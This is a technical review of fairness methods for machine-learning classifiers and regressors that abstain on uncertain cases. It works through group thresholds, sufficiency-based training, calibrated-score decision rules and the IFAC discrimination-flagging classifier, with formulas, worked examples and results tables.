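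Yin and colleagues also offer a version that counts the decisions people make when the model abstains. If the training data include human decisions, the programme can use the human answer wherever the model abstains and apply the disparity and no-harm limits to everyone's final outcome. In the case with 250 abstentions, group A would then meet the no-harm limit only if people got at most 100 of those decisions wrong. This version is closer to what "no harm" suggests, but the human decisions in the training data must resemble those people will make once the system is in use. Yin and colleagues leave a study with human participants to future work.

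### Comparing the guarantees

The two methods offer different kinds of assurance about people who were not in the data used to build them.

| | Schreuder and Chzhen | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A chosen value for each group | A minimum for each group |
| Disparity | Equal positive rates among decided cases | A maximum gap in positive rates or error rates, counted over everyone |
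| Group error | No limit | No higher than at full coverage |
| Data for the adjustment | Unlabelled cases | Labelled cases |
| Guarantee for new cases | Coverage and parity within a known distance | None, only test results |

Schreuder and Chzhen give a stronger guarantee than Yin and colleagues, but for weaker goals. They can do so because their rule requires estimating only two numbers per group and its constraints don't involve true labels. Yin and colleagues set limits closer to what many people would want, but they use neural networks to extend these limits to new cases, and they say the resulting loss is difficult to bound in theory. A designer who uses their method should therefore check every limit again on labelled data not used in training.

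*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* criticises both methods, along with other work on fair abstention, for usually checking only broad groups. A model can meet its limits for women as a whole and still fail low-income women in rural areas. The paper also objects that most such methods abstain based on confidence scores or user-chosen thresholds, without testing whether the evidence could support any prediction at all.

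Later work extends the approach based on unlabelled data. *Set to Be Fair* (2025) applies it to classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of one, with a parity constraint and a limit on the average size of the set. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, handle any number of labels and can combine parity with a limit on abstention. For a case x, their classifier chooses each possible action a, such as approving, refusing or abstaining, with a probability proportional to:

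exp( −β × ( loss(x, a) + λ₁ × cost₁(x, a) + λ₂ × cost₂(x, a) + … ) )

The loss is the probability that the action is a wrong prediction. Each constraint term measures how far the action pushes the classifier towards breaking one of the limits, and each λ is the weight on that limit. A larger β makes the choice less random. With the right weights and exact probabilities, the randomness adds at most ln(3)/β to the error when there are three actions, or 1.1 percentage points at β = 100.

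This method can make decisions without a record of each person's group, using an estimated probability that the person belongs to each group, given their other features. It can also aim for equalised odds, which Schreuder and Chzhen's rule can't. Both options weaken the guarantee because the designer has to estimate the costs. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the estimation error adds directly to their bound on how far the classifier can exceed its limits. For equalised odds, the designer needs accurate label probabilities within each group, which are hard to get for a small group with few labelled cases.

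## Training confidence scores to mean the same in every group

Most of the methods described so far correct a model's decisions after training, and many of them need to know each person's group to do so. A designer can instead change the training so that, for example, predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time in every group, and then use one confidence threshold for everyone. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, ICML 2021) takes this approach and uses group labels only during training.

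### Why every group's accuracy rises

Let c(x) be the probability that the model gives to its own prediction. If the score is calibrated by group, the model is right about a share c of the cases it decides with confidence c, whichever group they come from. A group's selective accuracy is then just an average of confidences:

selective accuracy of group g at τ = average of c(x) over cases in g with c(x) ≥ τ

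Raising the threshold removes the lowest numbers from this average, so the average can't fall. Precision can't fall either, because it equals the average score of the people the model flags, and a higher threshold removes the flags with the lowest scores. Lee and colleagues prove both results and show that accuracy and precision start above one half in every group. The falling curves that Jones and colleagues found on CelebA therefore can't occur for a group with calibrated scores.

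The guarantee doesn't cover miss rates, which reached 100% in the earlier example of patients without a chest drain even though the probabilities were exactly right. Lee and colleagues reuse three of Jones and colleagues' datasets, but they measure precision and their groups don't depend on the label, so their results don't show whether the original problem remains.

### A rise in every group can still widen the gap

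Suppose the model predicts "yes" for everyone in two equally large groups, and its scores are calibrated in both. Half of each group scores 0.60. The other half scores 0.99 in group A and 0.80 in group B. If the model never abstains, its accuracy is 79.5% in group A and 70% in group B, a gap of 9.5 points. If it abstains on everyone who scores 0.60, accuracy rises to 99% in group A and 80% in group B, and the gap doubles to 19 points. Precision equals accuracy here because every prediction is "yes".

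Lee and colleagues expect gaps to shrink in practice. They argue that the best-served group's precision usually gets close to 100% quickly and then has little room to rise, while the other group keeps improving. But group B can only keep improving if it has cases with higher confidence. Here is what happens if 10% of group B scores 0.99, 40% scores 0.80 and the rest still scores 0.60:

| Scores on which the model abstains | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Gap | Coverage, A | Coverage, B |
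|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 71.9% | 7.6 points | 100% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 99% | 83.8% | 15.2 points | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 and 0.80 | 99% | 99% | 0 points | 50% | 10% |

The gap first doubles, and by the time it closes, the model makes predictions for only a tenth of group B. Calibration by group makes each score mean the same thing in both groups, but the groups can still have different distributions of scores. If those distributions also matched, the groups' accuracies would be equal at every threshold.

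### A penalty on what the group adds

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its learned features, and a final layer turns those into a prediction. Call the features Φ(x). Lee and colleagues train the network so that the features satisfy sufficiency:

P( Y = 1 | Φ(x), G = a ) = P( Y = 1 | Φ(x), G = b )

When this holds, the true probability of a positive label given the features is calibrated by group. But the network's own score may not equal that probability. Suppose the features distinguish patients with a 95% chance of an effusion from patients with an 80% chance, but the final layer gives them all a score of 0.9. If group A has mostly 95% patients and group B mostly 80% patients, a score of 0.9 goes with a higher chance of an effusion in group A than in group B, even though the features are sufficient. The guarantee therefore also depends on an accurate final layer.

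To push the features towards sufficiency, the training adds a penalty to the usual prediction loss:

minimise: prediction loss + λ × I( Y; G | Φ(X) )

The second term is the conditional mutual information between the label and the group, and λ sets its weight. It measures how much better one could predict the label by learning the person's group when one already knows the features:

I( Y; G | Φ ) = average of log [ P( Y | Φ, G ) / P( Y | Φ ) ]

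It is zero exactly when the features are sufficient. Earlier fairness methods had also used mutual information, but they typically penalised information that the features carry about the group, which suits demographic parity. According to Lee and colleagues, those methods can't handle a condition on the features themselves or become unstable when they try. They therefore replace the penalty with an upper bound that is easier to calculate:

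upper bound = average of log P( Y | Φ, G ) − average of log P( Y | Φ, G′ )

G′ is a group drawn at random in proportion to the groups' sizes, independently of the person's actual group. The first term measures how well the predictor built for the person's own group performs, and the second measures how well the predictor for G′ performs. The bound is zero if the choice of predictor never matters.

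For example, suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 80% of the people with a certain set of features in group A have a positive label, compared with 60% in group B. The mutual information for these people is 0.024 (using natural logarithms), and the bound is about twice that, at 0.049. Both shrink to zero as the two percentages converge.

The bound holds because a randomly chosen group predictor does no better, on average, than a blend of all the group predictors, and no such blend can beat the best predictor that uses the features alone. (The published proof treats the blend and the best predictor as identical. That is only true when the groups have the same distribution of features, but the result doesn't depend on it.)

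Nobody knows the true group-specific probabilities, so the method estimates them by training an extra classifier for each group. The procedure is:

1. Start from a network trained in the ordinary way.
2. Hold the features fixed and train each group's classifier on that group's cases.
3. For every training case, compare how much probability its own group's classifier and a randomly chosen group's classifier give to the true label.
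4. Adjust the features to reduce the prediction loss plus λ times the average difference in log probability.
5. Adjust the shared final layer to reduce the prediction loss alone.
6. Return to step 2 and repeat.

After training, the designer discards the group classifiers and uses the shared one for everybody. One threshold then applies to all groups, which avoids the legal difficulty of treating two people with the same score differently.

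The penalty is weaker for small groups. If one of two groups makes up 5% of the training data, the random draw in step 3 picks the other group's classifier in only 9.5% of cases (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), and the difference is zero in the rest. The small group's classifier also has few cases to learn from. A designer may therefore need a larger λ when one group is small than when the two groups are equal in size.

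Sufficiency also allows the network's features to encode the group. If the features identify each person's group exactly, the group label adds nothing and the criterion holds automatically. A network that detects chest drains and gives accurate probabilities with and without one could satisfy it. When the features identify the group, the training penalty may be stricter than the criterion, because it applies each group's classifier to people from the other group, whose features are very different from those it was trained on.

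### Results on four datasets

Lee and colleagues compared their method with standard training and with group DRO, which trains on the worst group's loss. They tried several values of λ across all the datasets and used 0.7 throughout. The groups were men and women in Adult and CelebA, comments that do or don't mention Christianity in CivilComments, and X-rays with and without a support device, such as a chest drain, in CheXpert-device.

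They summarised each method with two numbers. The area under the accuracy curve is selective accuracy averaged over coverage levels, so higher is better. The area between the precision curves is the average gap in precision between the two groups, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Accuracy area, standard | Accuracy area, group DRO | Accuracy area, sufficiency | Precision gap, standard | Precision gap, group DRO | Precision gap, sufficiency |
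|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.931 | 0.911 | 0.887 | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.852 | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| CivilComments | 0.888 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.929 | 0.933 | 0.934 | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

The new method had the smallest gap on every dataset. On CheXpert-device, group DRO had a wider gap than standard training, while the new method halved it and improved precision for the worse-served group. Group DRO trains a model to reduce the worst group's loss, which doesn't necessarily make its positive predictions equally reliable across groups. The new method added little on CelebA, where group DRO had already removed most of the gap, and on CivilComments, where group DRO had halved a gap that was small to begin with.

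The Adult result is the most dramatic, but Lee and colleagues had altered the data. To reproduce the kind of bias that Jones and colleagues described, they deleted all but the first 50 high earners of one sex. With standard training, precision in the worse-served group then fell as the model abstained more. With the new method, the two groups' precisions quickly converged, and the average gap shrank from 22 points to about 2. However, the average selective error rose from 6.9% to 11.3%. The experiment shows that the penalty can correct a severe imbalance while making the model substantially less accurate, but it doesn't show how large either effect would be on the original census data.

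The CelebA figures also call for caution because they may make the improvement over standard training look larger than it is. Standard training's area of 0.852 means an average selective accuracy of about 85%, yet Sagawa and colleagues' standard model got 94.9% on CelebA without abstaining, and abstention normally raises accuracy. Either the baseline was weak or the curve didn't span all coverage levels.

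Neither area reveals who gained and who lost, or how coverage differed between the groups.

Lee and colleagues explain the narrower gap on Adult using margins, which are confidence scores with a minus sign for wrong predictions. Under standard training and group DRO, the two sexes had visibly different distributions of margins. With the new method, the distributions matched. This is the extra condition missing from the counterexample with scores of 0.99 and 0.80. But the penalty doesn't directly enforce matching distributions, so a designer would have to check for them in each new model.

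### When ordinary training is enough

Training for accuracy can produce sufficiency without a penalty term. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) relates a model's sufficiency gap, meaning how much group membership still predicts the outcome once the score is known, to how far the model is from the best possible predictor. In its experiments, more training examples lowered both the prediction loss and the sufficiency gap, which approached zero when the groups were defined by race. Removing features or restricting the model more heavily during training raised both the loss and the gap.

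This makes a penalty most useful when data are scarce, as in Adult after the deletions. It also weakens sufficiency as a standard of fairness, because if a model can satisfy it merely by being accurate, satisfying it is little evidence that the model's decisions are just. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* therefore concludes that group calibration is appropriate only where one expects ordinary machine learning, given enough data, to be fair.

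More data won't help if the model lacks relevant information. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) simulates cases where the label depends on the group even among people with identical features. Models without access to the group were miscalibrated within groups and violated sufficiency, while those that received it as an input were calibrated and satisfied sufficiency in every simulation, and usually predicted better. Giving the model the group may be simpler than adding a penalty, but it requires knowing each person's group when making a decision, which Lee and colleagues' method does not.

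### Predicting numbers

Many systems predict a quantity, such as a patient's medical costs next year, and can abstain when the prediction is too uncertain. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Regression under Fairness Criteria*, extended the sufficiency method to this case. Their model produces a prediction f(x) and an estimate v(x) of the variance, which is the expected squared distance between the true value and the prediction. It abstains when v(x) is above a threshold τ. The error for a group is the mean squared error on the cases the model decides:

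error of group g at τ = average of ( Y − f(x) )² over cases in g with v(x) ≤ τ

Abstention can hurt a group here too. On a dataset of insurance costs, lowering coverage reduced the error for women, the majority, but raised it for men. The dataset is partly synthetic, and the researchers had removed half of the men at random to create an imbalance.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial example. Two features, X₁ and X₂, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true value is X₁ + X₂ plus noise. The variance of the noise is 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂ for the 90% of people in the majority and 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂) for the rest. A high X₂ makes predictions less reliable for the majority but more reliable for the minority. A model that isn't given the group learns a blend of the two noise patterns that mostly reflects the majority. It therefore keeps its predictions for people with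 a low X₂, including the minority members for whom those predictions are least reliable.

One can calculate the errors exactly for a model that has learned the blended variance perfectly and abstains on half of all cases:

| Rule | Error, majority | Error, minority | Error, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Abstain on the half with the highest estimated variance | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
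| Abstain on the half with the highest X₁ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Using X₁ alone works because X₁ affects the noise the same way in both groups. Discarding X₂ makes the uncertainty estimate worse for the majority, so overall error is higher than with the full estimate, but both groups benefit from abstention.

Shah and colleagues turn this into a fairness criterion called monotonic selective risk. A model satisfies it if making the threshold stricter never raises the error of any group:

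error of group g at τ ≤ error of group g at τ′, whenever τ < τ′

They prove that either of two conditions is enough, provided that f and v are the true mean and variance given the features. The first is sufficiency of the learned features. The second, calibration for mean and variance, is easier to meet because it requires only that the true value have the same mean and variance in every group for any given features. The rest of the distribution may differ.

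The proof works the same way as the one for classifiers. Under either condition, a group's error equals the average of v(x) over the cases the model decides in that group. A stricter threshold removes the cases with the highest variance, so the average falls. As with classifiers, the gap between groups can still grow even if a group's error falls at every step.

Each condition has its own algorithm. The one for sufficiency trains a single network to predict both the mean and the variance, assuming that the true values are normally distributed around the mean. The penalty compares each group's own model with a randomly chosen group's model, as in the method for classifiers.

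The algorithm for calibration doesn't assume a normal distribution. It first trains a network to predict the mean, with a penalty equal to the extra squared error from using a random group's predictor instead of the predictor for the person's own group. It then trains a second network, with the same kind of penalty, to predict the first network's squared errors. Neither algorithm needs group labels after training.

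Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on three datasets. Besides the insurance costs, they predicted violent crime rates in American communities, comparing those where at least 20% of residents are Black with the rest. They also predicted test scores of premature infants from a trial of intensive childcare, comparing boys and girls. Each cell shows the error (lower is better) without and with the penalty, averaged over coverage levels and five runs.

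| Dataset and algorithm | Everyone | Majority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, sufficiency | 0.0371 → 0.0195 | 0.0342 → 0.0207 | 0.0442 → 0.0167 | 0.0069 → 0.0052 |
| Insurance, calibration | 0.0142 → 0.0099 | 0.0129 → 0.0087 | 0.0175 → 0.0120 | 0.0079 → 0.0051 |
| Crime, sufficiency | 0.0075 → 0.0079 | 0.0040 → 0.0045 | 0.0345 → 0.0296 | 0.0309 → 0.0298 |
| Crime, calibration | 0.0101 → 0.0117 | 0.0060 → 0.0082 | 0.0442 → 0.0375 | 0.0272 → 0.0257 |
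| Infants with childcare, sufficiency | 0.3053 → 0.2435 | 0.2000 → 0.2024 | 0.3509 → 0.2849 | 0.2266 → 0.2034 |
| Infants without, sufficiency | 0.2041 → 0.2017 | 0.2144 → 0.2169 | 0.1983 → 0.1877 | 0.0495 → 0.0398 |

In every row, the minority's error fell, by between 5% and 62%, and the gap narrowed, by between 4% and 35%. The gap narrowed least in the crime data, where the minority's error with the sufficiency penalty was still more than six times the majority's. Predictions for the majority of communities also got worse.

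Some of these differences could be noise. The gap for infants who received childcare fell by 0.023, while its standard deviation across runs was about 0.09. The team held back a fifth of that group's 139 infants for testing, or about 28. The curves also follow the criterion only approximately. For men in the insurance data, the sufficiency penalty stopped the error from rising as coverage fell, but the error stayed roughly flat instead of falling.

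### From calibrated scores to yes-or-no decisions

Canetti and colleagues showed that even when scores are calibrated in every group, a single cutoff can give unequal precision, because a group's precision depends on how many of its flagged members have very high scores. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, measured this disparity on FICO credit scores and worked out the most accurate way to remove it without abstaining.

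Benger and Ligett began with the most accurate rule for predicting who will repay a loan. Among approved applicants, 91% of white people and 79% of Black people repaid. Among refused applicants, 20% of white people and 13% of Black people would have repaid. Their method made the repayment rates the same for both groups, at 91% among approved applicants and 23% among refused applicants, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%.

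The improvement from 79% to 91% sounds good for Black applicants, but it comes from approving fewer of them. Let p be the share of approved applicants who repay, q the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, and π the share of the whole group who would repay. Then:

approval rate = ( π − q ) / ( p − q )

For Black applicants, the approval rate is (π − 0.13) / 0.66 before the change and (π − 0.23) / 0.68 after it, so it falls by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points whatever the value of π. The same calculation for white applicants gives a fall of at most about four points. The change spares some Black applicants a loan they couldn't have repaid, but it also denies loans to some who could have repaid them.

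Decisions about white applicants also involve a lottery. Their scores predict repayment well enough that an ordinary cutoff would be more reliable than the common standard. To match that standard, the rule ignores the scores of a randomly chosen share of white applicants and approves people in that share by chance, at the same rate as in the rest of the group. This is levelling down, because it makes decisions about white applicants less accurate without changing any decision about a Black applicant.

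Canetti and colleagues' rule uses two cutoffs per group and reaches the same kind of equality by abstaining on uncertain cases, which a person then decides. Most applicants would probably prefer this to the lottery, although the lottery doesn't require staff to decide cases.

On the COMPAS scores for predicting reoffending, Benger and Ligett's most accurate rule flagged Black defendants with a score of 5 or above. For white defendants it again needed a lottery, and the closest ordinary cutoff was 6. A Black defendant with a score of 5 would therefore always be flagged, but a white defendant with the same score would not always be, even though the method assumes the score means the same thing for both races.

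The loss of accuracy can be small. Benger and Ligett also predicted high incomes in California from census data. Over 100 random splits of the data, the remaining gaps between men and women averaged less than half a percentage point, both for precision and for the share of negative predictions that were wrong. Accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 81.9% for the unconstrained rule. The scores were only approximately calibrated because they had to estimate the calibration from training data.

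### Why equal precision conflicts with equalised odds

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a positive prediction is correct:

odds that a flag is right = ( true positive rate / false positive rate ) × ( base rate / (1 − base rate) )

Equalised odds makes the first factor the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the second factor differs, and so does precision. In the earlier example, the first factor was 8 in both groups, but precision was 77% in the group with a 30% base rate and 47% in the group with a 10% base rate. Precision can be equal despite different base rates only if the model's flags are always right (no false positives) or always wrong (no true positives).

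Starting from equal precision leads to the same conflict. Suppose that in both groups 80% of positive predictions are correct and 10% of people with a negative prediction are in fact positive. The formula for the approval rate then fixes how many people the model flags in each group, and everything else follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45% | 24% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
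| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 89% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 18% | 5% |

If a flag means loan approval, a creditworthy person in group B has a one in three chance of refusal, compared with one in nine in group A. Yet the lender's approvals and refusals are equally reliable in both groups.

A designer who chooses sufficiency can still limit how much error rates differ between groups. Benger and Ligett measure how far each group's true and false positive rates deviate from the overall rates. When the overall base rate, approval rate and precision are fixed, this deviation is proportional to the difference between the groups' base rates. Rules that satisfy sufficiency can deviate by different amounts, and the algorithm that finds the most accurate rule can also find the one closest to equalised odds. Benger and Ligett report that these two rules are often similar in accuracy,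 and that in one of their illustrations the two are identical.

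## Abstaining when a prediction looks discriminatory

The methods described so far adjust rates across whole groups, so they give a person who takes over a case no particular reason to doubt the model's prediction. Lenders and colleagues designed the Interpretable and Fair Abstaining Classifier (IFAC), which abstains when its confidence is low or when a prediction fits a pattern of discrimination. In the second case, it shows the reviewer the evidence for that pattern.

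IFAC works on top of any classifier that outputs probabilities. The designer trains the classifier on one part of the data, searches its predictions on a second part for discriminatory patterns, and sets confidence thresholds on a third.

### Rules that flag a subgroup

*A Fair Selective Classifier to Put Humans in the Loop* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that predicts with 74% probability that a woman in her sixties who works in sales has a low income. A bank might use such a prediction to judge whether she could repay a loan.

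IFAC first checks whether she matches a discriminatory association rule. Such a rule links a prediction to a combination of features that includes a sensitive one, such as sex or race. Here the rule is "woman, aged 60 to 69, in sales: low income". The measure of how much the sensitive feature matters is called selective lift:

selective lift = P( low income predicted | woman, 60–69, sales ) − P( low income predicted | not a woman, 60–69, sales )

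The classifier predicts a low income for 90% of the women and 40% of the others, so the selective lift is 50 percentage points.

To find the rules, IFAC uses a standard algorithm that lists every combination of features above a minimum frequency. It searches each group separately, including combinations such as Black women, so that rules about large groups don't crowd out rules about small ones. In the main experiments, a rule had to meet four conditions:

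- It covers at least 1% of the cases searched.
- At least 85% of the people who match it receive the prediction.
- Fewer than half of the people who match everything except the sensitive part receive it.
- The difference is statistically significant at the 1% level.

Together, the second and third conditions require a gap of more than 35 points, but they also exclude some very large gaps. If the classifier predicted a low income for 80% of the women and 20% of the others, IFAC would not flag the women, because 80% is below the minimum.

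The designer also chooses a reference group assumed to receive favourable treatment, such as white men. For that group, IFAC looks for rules that predict a high income, so it can also flag a prediction as too favourable.

Matching a rule is only the first test, because a rule uses only some of the features. The woman in sales might have less schooling than the men in her age group, or work fewer hours.

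### Comparing a person with similar people

The second test is situation testing. It takes its name from a method used in discrimination cases, where two testers who are alike except for race or sex apply for the same job or flat. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, turned it into an algorithm that looks for similar people in existing records. IFAC finds the k most similar people in the reference group and the k most similar people outside it, and calculates:

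discrimination score = share of the reference neighbours with a favourable label − share of the other neighbours with a favourable label

For the woman in sales, two of the three most similar white men have a high income, while none of the three most similar people outside that group do, so her score is 0.67. The main experiments used ten neighbours from each group, and a score above 0.3 counted as unfair.

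The two sets of neighbours have to be separate. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) describes a simpler measure that compares each person with their nearest neighbours from any group. According to the survey, if a lender refused all Black residents and accepted all white ones, this measure could show no discrimination, because each person's nearest neighbours would have received the same decision.

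### Two thresholds and four outcomes

A prediction counts as unfair only if it fails both tests. IFAC then compares the classifier's confidence with one of two thresholds, depending on the result:

| | Confidence at or above the threshold | Confidence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction not flagged as unfair | Keep it | Abstain |
| Prediction flagged as unfair | Abstain | Reverse it |

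The woman's 74% is above the threshold for flagged predictions, so IFAC abstains and a person decides. If it had been below, IFAC would have changed her predicted income to high without human review.

The designer sets the thresholds indirectly, by choosing the coverage and the maximum share of abstentions that may go to flagged predictions. Lenders and colleagues call this share the unfair reject weight. Here is what happens with 1,000 cases and 80% coverage, which allows 200 abstentions:

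| Predictions flagged as unfair | Weight | Abstentions for unfairness | Reversals | Abstentions for low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| 120 | 0.25 | 50 | 70 | 150 |
| 300 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

IFAC therefore has no fixed confidence level below which a flagged prediction counts as "uncertain". It abstains on the most confident flagged predictions until it has used up the abstentions allotted to them, and reverses the rest. In the last row it also keeps every unflagged prediction, including those that are barely better than chance.

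Lenders and colleagues argue for reversing predictions that are both unfair and uncertain because such predictions are probably wrong. But on a yes-or-no question, the classifier always predicts the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. If its probabilities are right, reversing a prediction made with 52% confidence gives an answer with a 48% chance of being correct, and reversing one made with 74% confidence gives an answer with a 26% chance. A reversal makes sense only if the probabilities are wrong for the flagged people, or if the recorded labels are unjust and the designer doesn't want to reproduce them.

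(The method of Yin and colleagues also reverses predictions, but to meet limits on group rates and not because of evidence about the individual.)

### Two managers with the same prediction

Lenders and colleagues illustrate the reviewer's role with two Black women in their thirties who work in management. The classifier predicts a low income for both. Both match the same rule, which covers Black women of that age in management because the classifier predicts low incomes for them much more often than for other people of the same age and occupation. Both also fail the second test, since most of the ten white men most similar to each woman have high incomes. IFAC abstains on both predictions and passes the explanations to a reviewer.

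Many of the white men matched with the first woman have more education than she does and work longer hours. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that this explains the difference in income, and keep the prediction. The white men matched with the second woman have the same education and working hours as she does, so the reviewer doesn't have that explanation and could overturn the prediction about her.

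In this example, the score is high in both cases, so the list of neighbours is more useful. The reviewer still has a lot to decide. In the doctoral thesis *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, Lenders (2024) cautions that a feature such as working hours may not fully justify different treatment.

It is also unclear what overturning the second prediction would achieve. Lenders and colleagues suggest that the reviewer consider how racism and sexism lower Black women's pay in management. But if this woman has been underpaid for those reasons, her income may really be low and the prediction correct. A bank that changed the prediction to "high" would then overestimate her ability to repay a loan. An employer using the same model to set salaries would have a much better reason to overturn it, because following the low prediction would continue the underpayment.

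### Results at 80% coverage

Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on two datasets. In ACSIncome, drawn from American census records, the classifier predicts whether people have a high income, and the reference group is white men. In the Wisconsin data, it predicts whether criminal defendants will avoid reoffending, and the reference group is white defendants. They compared IFAC with the same classifier deciding every case, and with abstention based only on uncertainty. They set the unfair reject weight to 1, so IFAC would reverse few predictions unless it flagged more than a fifth of all predictions.

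These are the accuracies among decided cases:

| Dataset and classifier | No abstention | Uncertainty only | IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, random forest | 78% | 83% | 80% |
| ACSIncome, neural network | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| ACSIncome, XGBoost | 81% | 87% | 84% |
| Wisconsin, random forest | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Wisconsin, neural network | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Wisconsin, XGBoost | 63% | 66% | 66% |

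(A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. XGBoost also combines trees, but builds each new one to correct the errors of the earlier ones.)

IFAC lost about three points of accuracy on ACSIncome because it used some of its abstentions on confident predictions, but its error rates differed less between groups. With the random forest, the difference between the highest and lowest group false negative rates was 0.4 with uncertainty-based abstention and 0.2 with IFAC. A false negative here is a high earner whom the classifier predicts to have a low income.

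| Group | No abstention | Uncertainty only | IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 33% | 26% | 37% |
| White women | 57% | 54% | 44% |
| Black men | 57% | 61% | 57% |
| Black women | 60% | 67% | 49% |
| Men of other races | 44% | 30% | 41% |
| Women of other races | 59% | 54% | 52% |

Lenders and colleagues write that uncertainty-based abstention lowered this rate only for white men and raised it for everyone else, but their figures show that it rose only for Black men and Black women. IFAC clearly did better for white women and Black women. Compared with no abstention, it did not help Black men, who ended up with the highest rate.

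Compared with no abstention, the range in false negative rates fell from 27 points to 20. Three of those seven points came from a lower rate in the worst-served group, and the other four from a higher rate among white men. As with the missed effusions in the X-ray example, white men's rate may have risen without any new mistakes, because IFAC abstained on some correct high-income predictions for them. IFAC also lowered their false positive rate from 24% to 18%. Whether this was levelling down, with white men left worse off, depends on how reviewers decided the cases IFAC abstained on.

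The figures for small groups are rough, with standard errors of about 10 points for Black women and 17 to 26 points for people of other races. But the neural network and XGBoost showed the same overall pattern. For XGBoost, the range was 65 points under uncertainty-based abstention and 29 under IFAC.

The effect was weaker on the Wisconsin data. With the random forest, the range of false negative rates was 13 points with uncertainty-based abstention and 10 with IFAC. With XGBoost, it was 14 points for both methods, and their ranges of false positive rates and of positive predictions were also the same. Lenders and colleagues attribute this to an overly strict definition of unfairness. When they counted every prediction that matched a rule as unfair, whatever its discrimination score, the random forest's error rates became nearly equal across races. But this change removed the requirement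 of an individual comparison, which is meant to separate unfair predictions from justified ones.

Lowering the unfair reject weight narrowed the gaps in positive predictions on ACSIncome but also lowered accuracy, especially at high coverage. At a weight of 0.25, IFAC reversed most of the predictions it flagged. This is in some tension with Lenders and colleagues' criticism of methods that change labels arbitrarily to satisfy a group measure.

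IFAC's developers did not compare it with Schreuder and Chzhen's method, saying that method handles only one sensitive feature with two values. However, the method's constraints apply to any number of groups, so a designer could treat each combination of race and sex as a group. Without a direct test of the two methods, it is hard to know whether IFAC's rules and neighbour comparisons reduce disparities more efficiently than group thresholds would.

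### What the tests for unfairness can miss

Situation testing depends on what counts as similar. Lenders's thesis notes that the 2011 algorithm adds up the differences between two people's features without weighting them by importance. A loan applicant with a worse credit history can therefore count as just as similar as one who wants a larger loan. The thesis proposes learning a weight w for each feature i:

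distance between x and y = √( Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

The algorithm compares people only within each group and chooses weights that put those with the same label close together and those with different labels far apart. Lenders proves that a feature gets a weight of zero if it is connected to the label only through the sensitive attribute. For example, if height predicted income only because men are taller, it wouldn't affect the distance. Learning the weights this way removes some arbitrary choices, but they still come from historical labels.

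Ten neighbours are also a small sample. If half of the similar people on each side have high incomes, so that there is no real difference between the two sides, a score above 0.3 would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. With five neighbours and a threshold of 0.2, which a later prototype used, this would happen 17% of the time. These false alarms can affect only people in flagged subgroups, because a prediction must also match a rule. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) adds a test of statistical significance to the comparison, but it also requires a causal model of how the features influence one another.

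Historical labels can hide discrimination that happened earlier. If an employer pays women in sales less than similar men, situation testing can detect the difference in income. If the employer instead refuses to promote women, the nearest white men will be those in the same junior jobs, who also have low incomes, so the score will be close to zero.

The same labels make it hard to judge whether the method worked. IFAC's accuracy on ACSIncome may be lower because its predictions are worse, or partly because it doesn't reproduce unjust outcomes. Lenders's thesis offers a way to tell these explanations apart, using 856 records of high school students with two labels each. One label records whether the student passed an exam, and the other is based on a volunteer's guess of the grade from a short profile. Among students who had passed, the volunteers predicted failure for 23% of the boys and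 12% of the girls. A designer can train a fairness method on the guesses and test it on the real results. Some methods that looked good by the usual measures did less well on this test, but the IFAC experiments didn't include it.

Those records also show the risk in choosing a reference group. Someone who assumed that boys were the favoured group would have searched for unfairly low predictions about girls and unfairly high ones about boys, when they should have searched for the reverse.

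### Whether the explanations help reviewers

Lenders argues in a thesis that situation testing should only flag possible discrimination, and that a human auditor should judge whether the neighbours are similar enough to support the charge. IFAC follows this advice when it abstains but not when it reverses a prediction. *A GUI for the Fair & Explainable Selective Classifier IFAC* (Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti, 2025) gives an example from a prototype. The classifier predicted a low income, with 52% confidence, for a white woman with an associate degree who worked more than 50 hours a week. Her discrimination score was 0.6, so IFAC marked the prediction for reversal. The classifier was more confident about three other women in the same subgroup, and IFAC abstained.

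The prototype shows the neighbours in tables and highlights the features on which they differ from the person being assessed. This would help a reviewer notice that the men matched with the first manager worked longer hours. But reviewers can't change the decisions they see, and the prototype covers only income prediction. Lenders and colleagues ran no user study of IFAC, and the thesis acknowledges that nobody had tried it in a real setting such as hiring or lending.

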